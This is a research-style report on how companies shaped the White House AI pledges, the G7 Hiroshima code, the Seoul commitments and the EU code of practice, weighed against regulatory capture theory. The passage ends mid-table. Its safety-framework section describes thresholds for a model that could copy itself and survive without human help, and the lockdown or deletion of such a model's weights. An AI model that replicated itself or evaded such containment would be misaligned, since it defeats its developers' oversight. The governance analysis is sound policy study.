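# Industry authorship of international AI codes of conduct and voluntary commitments

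## The texts, their drafters and the charge of capture

Between 2023 and 2025, governments issued several reference texts on how companies should develop and release the most advanced AI models. Four matter most: pledges that seven US companies made to the White House, a code of conduct from the G7 group of large advanced economies, company safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, and a European Union code of practice. Much of their content was already the practice of the companies they address, and sometimes the wording came from those companies too. Some critics call this regulatory capture. A more favourable reading is that governments wrote down the best practice available, and the people who knew it worked for the companies.

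The companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide variety of tasks) at or near the highest current level of capability. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which sets out the pledges of July 2023, "frontier" meant the strongest models then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and pledges about particular models covered only more powerful ones. The Seoul definition, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under either definition, the threshold rises whenever a leading company releases a stronger model.

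### Pledges, codes, standards and laws

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes in public, usually after agreeing on the wording with a government. If the company breaks it, journalists and officials can complain, but no regulator can enforce the promise as such. A code of conduct is guidance that a government or association issues to a whole class of organizations, including those that did not help write it. An example is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The G7 governments call it "voluntary guidance" and promised only to work on proposals for monitoring whether organizations follow it.

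Technical standards are more detailed and specify, for example, how to run a test or mark an image as AI-generated. Experts negotiate them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and many of those experts work for the companies that will use the standards. A standard is not binding by itself, but a law or contract may refer to it, and ignoring it then becomes expensive. Legislatures pass laws, and regulators and courts enforce them with penalties.

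The EU code falls between a code of conduct and a law. The binding EU AI Act imposes duties on model providers, the EU's term for companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties concerning systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from those models' capabilities. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the code, while other companies must show this another way. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

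Companies that sign the code can still face enforcement under the Act. The code carries no presumption of conformity, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), so regulators need not assume that a signatory complies. The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

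| Date | Text | Issuing body | Addressees | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | US government, jointly with the companies | Seven US companies | Voluntary; the companies intend the pledges to last until regulation covers the same issues |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima code | G7 governments | Any organization that develops advanced AI, including academic and public bodies | Voluntary guidance |
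| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies from several continents, later 20 | Voluntary; each company publishes its own safety framework |
| 10 July 2025 | EU code | European Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models; the safety chapter concerns only those whose models carry systemic risk | Voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law |

The main product of the Seoul commitments is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. More companies signed after the summit, the last of them in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025)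 reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU member states, confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate for its purpose.

The name of the issuing body does not reliably show who wrote a text. In its press release on the Seoul commitments, the UK government said that it and South Korea had "secured" the companies' agreement, which suggests that the governments asked the companies to commit, but AGORA lists the same document as a private-sector company's proposal. The formal authorship of the EU code is clearer. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Most of the European dispute is about how much influence each of those stakeholders had.

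### What counts as capture

People use the word "capture" loosely, often for any rule that an industry likes. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it more strictly: an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore say what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone could prove them wrong. They must also show that policy moved away from it in the industry's direction, and that the industry acted with that aim, effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of the move.

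A benefit to industry does not prove capture, since it could come from coincidence, an official's mistake, or a rule that also serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission regulating the railroads would come to share their views. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer expected them to.

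Carpenter and Moss concede that this high bar may cause some real capture to go undiagnosed. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of AI policy in the United States by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, sets a somewhat lower one. Its definition of capture is an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers, with no separate proof of intent required. The difference matters for AI because so much influence comes through expertise. An official who relies on a company's engineers to explain which tests are feasible may come to share the company's view without any pressure. Wei and colleagues could count that as capture if the resulting policy was against the public interest, but the stricter definition would also require that the company set out to achieve it.

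The public interest is the hardest element to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter describes one way to define it, by looking at what the legislature intended when it passed the relevant statute. This works fairly well for the EU code, because the AI Act sets out the duties the code is meant to serve. The other three texts are not based on a statute, so the nearest substitute is what the governments said they wanted. The White House, for example, wanted companies to establish that a product is safe before releasing it. Preventing harm is also the least contested goal among specialists. Wei and colleagues asked in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals. Harm prevention came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

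Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would gain from scrapping the regulation or starting again. The comparison is harder for voluntary texts, because the alternative to a pledge might have been no rule at all or a law that the pledge made seem less urgent.

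### Rules too weak, and rules that burden rivals

The economists who developed capture theory mostly worried about industries obtaining regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and contrast it with corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Different people make these two charges in the debate over AI.

Civil society groups usually allege that the rules are too weak. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organizations that monitor lobbying, reported that technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting of the EU code and had used them to weaken it, according to Euronews (2025). *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) objected to the access that a few US companies had near the end of the process. *Big AI's Regulatory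 Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, and counted 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" formed one of the two most common groups of cases. The count is good evidence that the industry tried to influence the rules and of how it did so, but it does not show whether any particular text became weaker as a result.

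The second charge tends to come from deregulators and from developers of open-weight models, which publish their models' trained parameters so that others can download, run and modify them. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He argued, and repeated in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that these would eliminate competition from startups and open models. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, made much the same accusation after Anthropic publicized an AI-driven cyberattack, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack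 fears for regulatory capture*. The CFA Institute (2026) reports that LeCun wants to regulate how people deploy AI and leave research and development alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the charge. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he said he had "never advocated" such a ban. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), his stated worry is that developers of open-weight models cannot revoke access or update safeguards after release. If that worry is sound, a rule requiring developers to keep those powers would burden open-weight developers whatever its sponsors' motives, so the burden alone cannot settle whether the charge is true. Wei and colleagues also observe that some corporate accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser's own interests.

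Much of this second debate also concerns enacted or proposed US laws. It applies to the four international texts only to the extent that their wording enters binding rules or becomes a condition of doing business.

Both charges draw on the same structural argument, set out in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), that concentrated industry groups have more resources and a stronger interest in legislation than the diffuse public, and that fast innovation and unequal access to information widen the gap. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the danger of capture, which it notes need not involve corruption, as one reason to avoid a central government regulator. But an industry with these advantages could just as well use them to get weak rules or none. Carpenter and Moss warn about this step from diagnosing capture to arguing for deregulation.

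The specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 were mostly worried about weak rules. Only three discussed the use of policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet commercialized their products successfully and so had no reason to use regulation to keep out competitors. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is much less convincing today. The high cost of training is still some evidence against the idea that paperwork keeps startups from developing frontier models, but it hardly applies to companies that release smaller or open models.

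### Telling capture from useful standardization

Standardization is useful when a public body takes a practice that developers have tried, states it in common terms, and turns it into a minimum that outsiders can check and improve. Industry authorship is then mainly a source of knowledge. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, and they would not call it capture if companies persuaded officials to adopt a policy that was good for the public. From outside, though, such persuasion can look like capture. When the EU code appeared, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (quoted in Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Supporters can read that as a promise that the code will work in practice, and critics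 as an admission of capture.

Four questions help to separate the two.

A commitment's additionality is what it makes a signatory do that it was not already doing and would not otherwise have done. The Seoul text includes a pledge to implement "current best practices", which some signatories presumably already followed. Such a pledge may still have value if it brings a laggard up to the level of the others or makes it awkward for a leader to slip back.

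Asking whether industry got drafters to drop options that others sought comes closest to what Carpenter and Moss demand, because successive drafts can show a shift and lobbying papers can show who wanted it. This test will miss agenda-setting, which is influence over which options anyone considers, because an option that nobody put forward can't be deleted from a draft. Interviewees raised agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held, more than any other channel of influence. One feared that companies' own safety policies and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

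The texts differ in whether anyone but the companies can enforce or revise them. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and it may change its approach if it publicly explains why. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is backed by a statute.

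A rule-taker is a company or country that has to follow a text it had little part in writing. A voluntary text places no burden on rule-takers until a law, a regulator or a large customer begins to treat it as the norm. A single document can then involve both forms of capture. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into regulation, because they would avoid new compliance spending while their competitors had to pay to reach the same level.

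## From the White House commitments to the G7 Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima code is an early case in which wording that the US government and a few companies had agreed on became guidance for a whole field. The G7 issued it just over three months after the White House pledges. Eight of the code's eleven actions correspond to the eight pledges, in a different order, and some passages are identical for 20 words or more. But the G7 governments softened many of the verbs and added subjects that the pledges barely mentioned, such as human rights and copyright.

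### How the pledges map onto the actions

| White House pledge | Hiroshima action | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models internally and externally | 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks | Adds nuclear risks, threats to democracy and human rights, and chain reactions |
| 2. Share safety information | 4. Share information and report incidents | Adds incident reports; drops a reference to a US government risk framework |
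| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 6. Invest in security controls | Extends to physical security, algorithms, servers and datasets |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities after release | Adds monitoring for misuse; rewards become one optional example |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | 7. Authenticate content and show its origin | Covers all kinds of content, but only where technically feasible |
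| 6. Report capabilities and limitations | 3. Report capabilities and limitations | Adds evaluations of risks to human rights |
| 7. Research societal risks | 8. Research societal, safety and security risks | Adds democratic values and environmental impacts |
| 8. Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 9. Apply AI to the world's greatest challenges | Refers to the UN Sustainable Development Goals |
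| None | 5. Adopt and disclose governance policies | Largely new |
| Passing mentions in pledges 2 and 5 | 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | Largely new |
| None | 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Largely new |

The overlap is easiest to see in the passages on testing. In the White House text, the companies promise red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, for five kinds of risk. Action 1 of the G7 code lists the same five in the same order, slightly expanded, and adds two more at the end. Under both texts, developers should examine how a model could help someone find and exploit software flaws, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". The G7 copied that phrase as part of an unchanged run of 27 words. The caveat lets a developer keep a hazardous capability in a product if defenders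 can use it too.

Two other passages from the White House commitments appear almost unchanged in the G7 code. Both texts call for a "robust insider threat detection program" as strong as the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. Both also specify that data on the origin of AI-generated content "should include an identifier of the service or model that created the content". The White House let companies leave "any identifying user information" out of that data. The G7 shortened this to "user information", which makes the exemption slightly wider.

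A 27-word match is too long to be a coincidence, and the American text came first. The two texts could in theory share an earlier unpublished source, but US officials had said openly that they meant to turn the pledges into an international text.

### Softer verbs

The White House text is a promise by named companies, and its usual verb is "commit". The G7 governments were addressing organizations that had not promised anything, and they mostly wrote "should" or "encouraged". The difference in wording is partly just grammar, since a government cannot make a promise on behalf of a company that has not agreed to it.

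The governments did, however, weaken the commitment on rewards for finding flaws. The seven companies "commit to establishing" bounty systems, contests or prizes, or to including AI in their existing bounty programs. Under action 2, organizations are "encouraged to consider, for example, facilitating" outside reports by such means. The governments also weakened the commitment on tools for checking whether a company's system made a particular image. The companies said that they "will also develop" these tools, while under action 7 organizations "should also endeavor" to do so. The language on public reporting remained stronger, and organizations should still publish a transparency report for every significant new release.

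A few promises remain in the G7 code. In action 1 organizations "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks, and in action 8 they "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on safety. Action 1 also refers to "Organizations making these commitments", which has no clear meaning in guidance that nobody has signed. The phrase closely resembles "Companies making this commitment", which opens the explanation of every White House pledge, and may be left over from that text. But the European Commission, which helped draft the code, still expected companies to sign it, and the phrase would suit a document with signatories.

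The code's softer verbs made little difference to the original seven companies, whose pledges remained in place. Other companies received a weaker request than those seven had accepted. The wording is therefore hard to read as an attempt by the leading companies to impose obligations on their rivals.

### What the G7 added

In the preamble to the Hiroshima code, the G7 governments went well beyond the White House pledges. They wrote that organizations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The White House text has no such prohibition. The G7 did not define "substantial", so a developer would have to decide for itself when the prohibition applied.

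Under Action 5, on governance, organizations should write and disclose risk-management policies, keep them up to date and train their staff to follow them. These policies loosely resemble the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul the following May, but Action 5 doesn't include any thresholds.

The treatment of intellectual property changed most. In the White House text, the term covers only the companies' own property, chiefly the model weights, which they promise to guard against theft. The G7 kept that passage and added a provision on other people's property. Under action 11, organizations are encouraged to respect privacy and intellectual property rights, "including copyright-protected content", and to take appropriate measures to manage the quality of their training data. Frontier developers had a commercial reason to leave copyright out, since they train models on large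 amounts of other people's work. Its inclusion is some evidence that the governments did more than copy an industry text, although "encouraged" is the weakest verb in the code.

The G7 code has no equivalent of the companies' pledge to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. The G7 also dropped the list of named models that had set the scope of the pledges and referred only to "the most advanced AI systems".

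In the last addition, the G7 governments promised to work on monitoring, in consultation with the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries). The White House text contains no plan for monitoring the pledges.

### Who drafted the two texts

The public record on the White House commitments is thin. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* gives the most detailed contemporary account of the preparations. In April 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to discuss security risks, and urged them to consider watermarking AI-generated content. In May the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were among those who met Vice President Harris. By 21 July the text was ready, and senior figures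 from all seven companies came to the White House to discuss it.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the voluntary commitments a "White House-led process". That suggests that officials drafted them, although a signatory has reasons to credit the government. An official told reporters that some of the pledges would change what the companies were doing, which also implies that the government had asked for something.

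Neither the White House nor the companies appear to have published any drafts, named the people who wrote the text or described what each side gave up. Some of the exceptions look like points that a company would raise, though a well-informed official could also have thought of them. The watermarking pledge, for instance, excludes the default voices of AI assistants, and companies have to publish findings on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that disclosure is responsible. The companies agreed to the phrases that later passed into the Hiroshima code, but it is unclear whether those phrases came from them or from the government.

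G7 leaders started the Hiroshima process at their summit on 19 May 2023. Twelve days later, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating transatlantic policy, met in Luleå, Sweden. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023) summarizes a panel there on large AI models. Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission announced a joint EU-US code of conduct that would offer companies voluntary standards before legislation passed. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the council's work would eventually become part of the G7's. According to Inside Privacy (2023), the plan was to present the finished code to G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal.

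Three company heads spoke on the panel: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jonas Andrulis of the German developer Aleph Alpha. Amodei wanted the EU and the US to fund the development of standards and evaluations, and eventually adopt common ones as "raw material" for rules. Andrulis wanted regulation limited to what was necessary. Smith welcomed the prospect of the G7, India and Indonesia acting together.

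The other three speakers came from a Swedish AI center, an algorithmic auditing firm and a digital rights group, the Center for Democracy & Technology. Its head, Alexandra Reeve Givens, warned that AI audits must avoid capture. She added that a self-selecting group of people comfortable with the technology tended to dominate AI governance.

Vestager announced the code in the opening statement, before any of the companies had spoken, so their remarks in Luleå cannot have produced the idea, and it would be wrong to treat the panel as a drafting session. But two of the future White House signatories had direct access there to the officials in charge while the code was still only a plan. Civil society also had access, with one seat for a rights group.

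The White House pledges then gave the negotiators a text. Their preamble includes a plan to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a fact sheet from the same month, lists 20 countries that the administration had already consulted about the pledges, including the other six G7 members. The following week, Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the US would use the G7 to "expand and internationalise these commitments". The companies wanted the same thing. In a Microsoft blog post reported by FedScoop, Smith wrote that he hoped the global discussions about a code would include the pledges.

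Officials in Washington and Brussels gave different accounts of where the code came from. The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) says the US "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the G7. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) traces the work to the announcement in Luleå and does not mention the White House. It says the EU and the other G7 members jointly developed eleven guiding principles, informed by a stakeholder survey, and based the code on them. The Commission did not say who answered the survey or what changed as a result.

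The wording of the eight actions that match the pledges favors the American account. The passages on human rights and personal data fit better with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's remark that the code reflected "EU values", but no published draft shows which government proposed those passages.

On the day the code appeared, Inflection AI, which had signed the White House pledges, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July". It added that the code would make such commitments operate globally and not only in the US, and that "a group of leading AI companies" supported the code, without naming them. The statement is good evidence of how one signatory understood the code, but not of whether any company saw or edited a draft.

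As far as anyone can document, the companies influenced the Hiroshima code mainly through the US government. The US brought to the negotiation a text that the companies had already accepted, so they did not need to persuade seven governments separately. This was a fairly pure case of agenda-setting, but the companies did not have complete control, since the other governments added subjects that the companies had not offered.

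### How the OECD built the monitoring tool

In October 2023, the Commission wrote that the first signatories of the code would follow "in the near future". In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the code. The OECD created a self-reporting questionnaire for organizations, known as the HAIP reporting framework after the Hiroshima AI Process. The closest thing to a list of signatories came from this framework in 2025.

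Companies had a visible part in designing it. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names 17 organizations on the task force that informed the work:

- Eight were US companies or parts of them: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind (based in London), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- Six were companies from other countries: iGenius, Leonardo, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT and OpenText.
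- The rest were the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, France's national testing laboratory LNE, and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

All seven companies that made the White House pledges in July 2023, except Inflection, therefore had a seat on the task force. The OECD describes the framework on that page as a collaboration with all stakeholder communities, including civil society. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, a page for organizations that want to report, says the OECD was "informed by leading AI developers". The task force's membership fits the second description better.

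The OECD tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organizations from ten countries took part, including developers, start-ups, academic bodies and auditing firms. None came from France or Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency that year. The OECD then planned to shorten the text, compare it with existing frameworks to avoid duplication, and create a brand for organizations that report.

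The framework opened on 7 February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections. They cover an organization's risk identification, risk management and security, public disclosures, governance and incident handling, marking of AI-generated content, funding of safety research, and efforts to spread the benefits of AI. The answers are public, so anyone can compare them with the code.

Nobody audits the reports that organizations submit under the Hiroshima framework. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organization attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge and renews them every year. The OECD's staff check that the organization is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". The OECD can ask for further evidence in private, and it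 can remove an organization whose conduct contradicts its report, but a journalist, researcher or whistleblower would normally have to expose the contradiction.

Business groups welcomed this arrangement. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) supported reporting "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations". In *Hiroshima AI Process*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, also called the first reports a meaningful step but urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law.

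### Who reported, and what they disclosed

At the launch, 13 companies had promised to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Twelve of them had reported by April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists 19 organizations in that first batch, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, many Japanese companies (among them NEC, NTT and SoftBank), and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Amazon, the thirteenth company, reported on 31 October. By the end of the year, there were 25 reports.

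*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest outside assessment and is based on the first 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models, which made the reports hard to compare. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Organizations described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans.

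The questions were partly at fault. Many asked whether an organization did a certain thing, which it could answer by confirming that it had a policy. Some developers of the largest models relied heavily on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail because they can point to material they control. Among other changes, Bogen and colleagues want organizations to disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit and what they found.

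They also noticed that fewer than half of the 17 task-force members had reported. This is some evidence against the idea that companies shaped the framework to suit themselves, because a company would presumably be willing to answer a questionnaire it had designed to be easy. Some members may have joined the task force to limit what the OECD would ask of everyone, and others may have decided that reporting under the finished framework wasn't worth the effort. There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

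The OECD released a second version on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so that readers can count how many organizations claim a given practice. The new version also has questions about AI agents and separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or only use them. More than 50 organizations, including Amazon and Mistral AI, had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026).

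Organizations submitted 31 reports between June and September, and by 19 November 2026 the OECD's public list had grown to 35 for the year. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, joined them. The list shows no 2026 report from Amazon or Mistral AI, although the OECD accepts reports at any time and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. Meta and Databricks, which both sat on the task force, are not on the list for either year.

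Participation has grown mainly among organizations that use AI or build products on other companies' models. The 2026 list includes the Paris transport operator RATP, a freelance marketplace and several small consultancies. The OECD intended this and had redesigned the form with smaller companies in mind. But it means that a rising number of reports is weak evidence that the developers of the most advanced systems, for whom the G7 wrote the code, are complying with it.

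The tick boxes have already made the answers more useful. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 reporting organizations build or deploy AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. In July 2023, the White House pledges listed "the effects of system interaction and tool use" among the risks to test for, and the G7 copied those words into action 1.

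## From company safety frameworks to the Seoul commitments

The White House pledges and the Hiroshima code call on developers to look for dangerous capabilities in their models, but neither text defines a level of danger at which developers have to stop. Companies wrote safety frameworks to define such a level. Anthropic published one in September 2023, the UK government described the same approach in a guide five weeks later, and 16 companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own. The Seoul text gives governments fewer ways to check on a company than the UK guide did. But the companies in Seoul promised to stop if they could not control a model's risks, while the guide had only suggested such a commitment.

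### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company names a capability that could do great harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The company tests its models to see how close they are to the threshold and specifies in advance which safeguards a model above it would need. It promises to halt training or release if a model reaches the threshold before those safeguards are ready, and not to resume until they are.

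Anthropic (2023) designed the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, was developing. The policy covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorts models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2.

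A model reaches level 3 if it can make deliberate mass harm substantially more likely than it already is with search engines and textbooks, or if it has an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for the second capability at a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks. That threshold is clear, but two people looking at the same results could easily disagree about whether a model made a biological attack "substantially" more likely. Anthropic acknowledged that tests for this kind of misuse were "fundamentally difficult".

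Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better training methods. Anthropic aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. For example, if the warning came at 100 units and the danger at 600, a model tested at 99 would trigger no warning, but it would be tested again by 396, well before it became dangerous.

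This works only if the company knows how far the warning is from the danger. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its techniques.

Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would secure the weights so well that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them, and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it would have leading experts spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously harmful help from the model, and would deploy it only if they failed. The same test would apply to releasing the weights, though Anthropic noted that passing it might then be "difficult or impossible", since users could remove the safeguards. A law modeled closely on this policy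 would therefore burden open-weight developers most.

Suppose a model scores 50% on the replication tasks halfway through training. If level 3 security is ready, Anthropic activates it and continues. If not, Anthropic pauses training and investigates. If it concludes that the test was too cautious, it must write a new one and update the policy before resuming. If the model is close to level 3, training stays paused until the security is in place. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights, and senior staff including the chief executive decide whether to delete them.

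Anthropic makes all of these judgments itself. Its board must approve changes to the policy, and there have been several, including a complete rewrite in February 2026. A designated officer reports to the board every quarter, but no step in the halting procedure requires Anthropic to tell a government. The policy also allows a "substantial loosening" of the limits in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic would consult governments before using that exception.

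Government texts also influenced companies. Anthropic's security measures for its existing models repeat almost word for word the White House pledges' provisions on limiting access to model weights, detecting insider threats and storing the weights securely. Anthropic wrote that its level 2 deployment measures also "overlap substantially" with the pledges. Beyond the pledges, the policy mainly added the thresholds and the rule for halting.

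### The UK guide of October 2023

In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). That press release reported that six had done so. The government's page of policies lists seven companies, including Inflection. The same seven had made the White House pledges in July.

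On the same day, 27 October, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), its own guide to what such policies might contain. The guide describes nine processes. Six match the July pledges: testing, reporting and information sharing, security, vulnerability reports, labels for AI-generated material, and research on risks. The UK merged two of the eight pledges into one process and left out the promise to apply AI to society's greatest challenges. It also added two processes, on preventing misuse and on auditing training data.

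The guide opens with the remaining process, "responsible capability scaling", which consists of seven practices:

1. Assess risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring them.
2. Specify risk thresholds in advance.
3. Commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold, then assess the risk that remains.
4. Adapt the safeguards to each stage of development and deployment.
5. Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards.
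6. Share details with governments and other AI companies.
7. Set up internal accountability and external verification.

This is very close to Anthropic's policy in name and structure. Both documents also warn about "overshooting" a threshold and recommend a buffer to prevent it. The guide does not name a company as the source of these practices, so any direct borrowing from Anthropic is an inference, though the press release said that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action. Both documents may also have drawn on the same people, since the government thanked the Alignment Research Center, then the parent organization of ARC Evals, as a contributor.

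The other contributors were four Oxford academics and eight research, policy and professional organizations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). No AI company is on the list. But the government wrote that it had engaged with companies throughout the guide's development and had shown the text before publication to those publishing policies. It did not say whether they had asked for changes.

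Officials did more than copy company practice. They wanted companies to tell the authorities when a model met a threshold, which Anthropic's policy did not require. They also recommended giving outside evaluators enough time, versions of the model without safety measures, and the ability to fine-tune it. However, they called the whole guide a "potential menu" and wrote that companies would be best placed to decide which parts applied to them.

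### The eight paragraphs of the Seoul text

The Seoul commitments consist of an opening section and eight numbered paragraphs. Nearly everything in the numbered paragraphs has a precedent in the UK guide, and most of it has a parallel in Anthropic's policy.

| Seoul paragraph | Forerunner in the UK guide | Parallel in Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across a model's life cycle | Practice 1 | Tests during training and every three months |
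| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Practice 2 | Capabilities that define each safety level |
| III. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Practice 3 | Security and deployment measures for each level |
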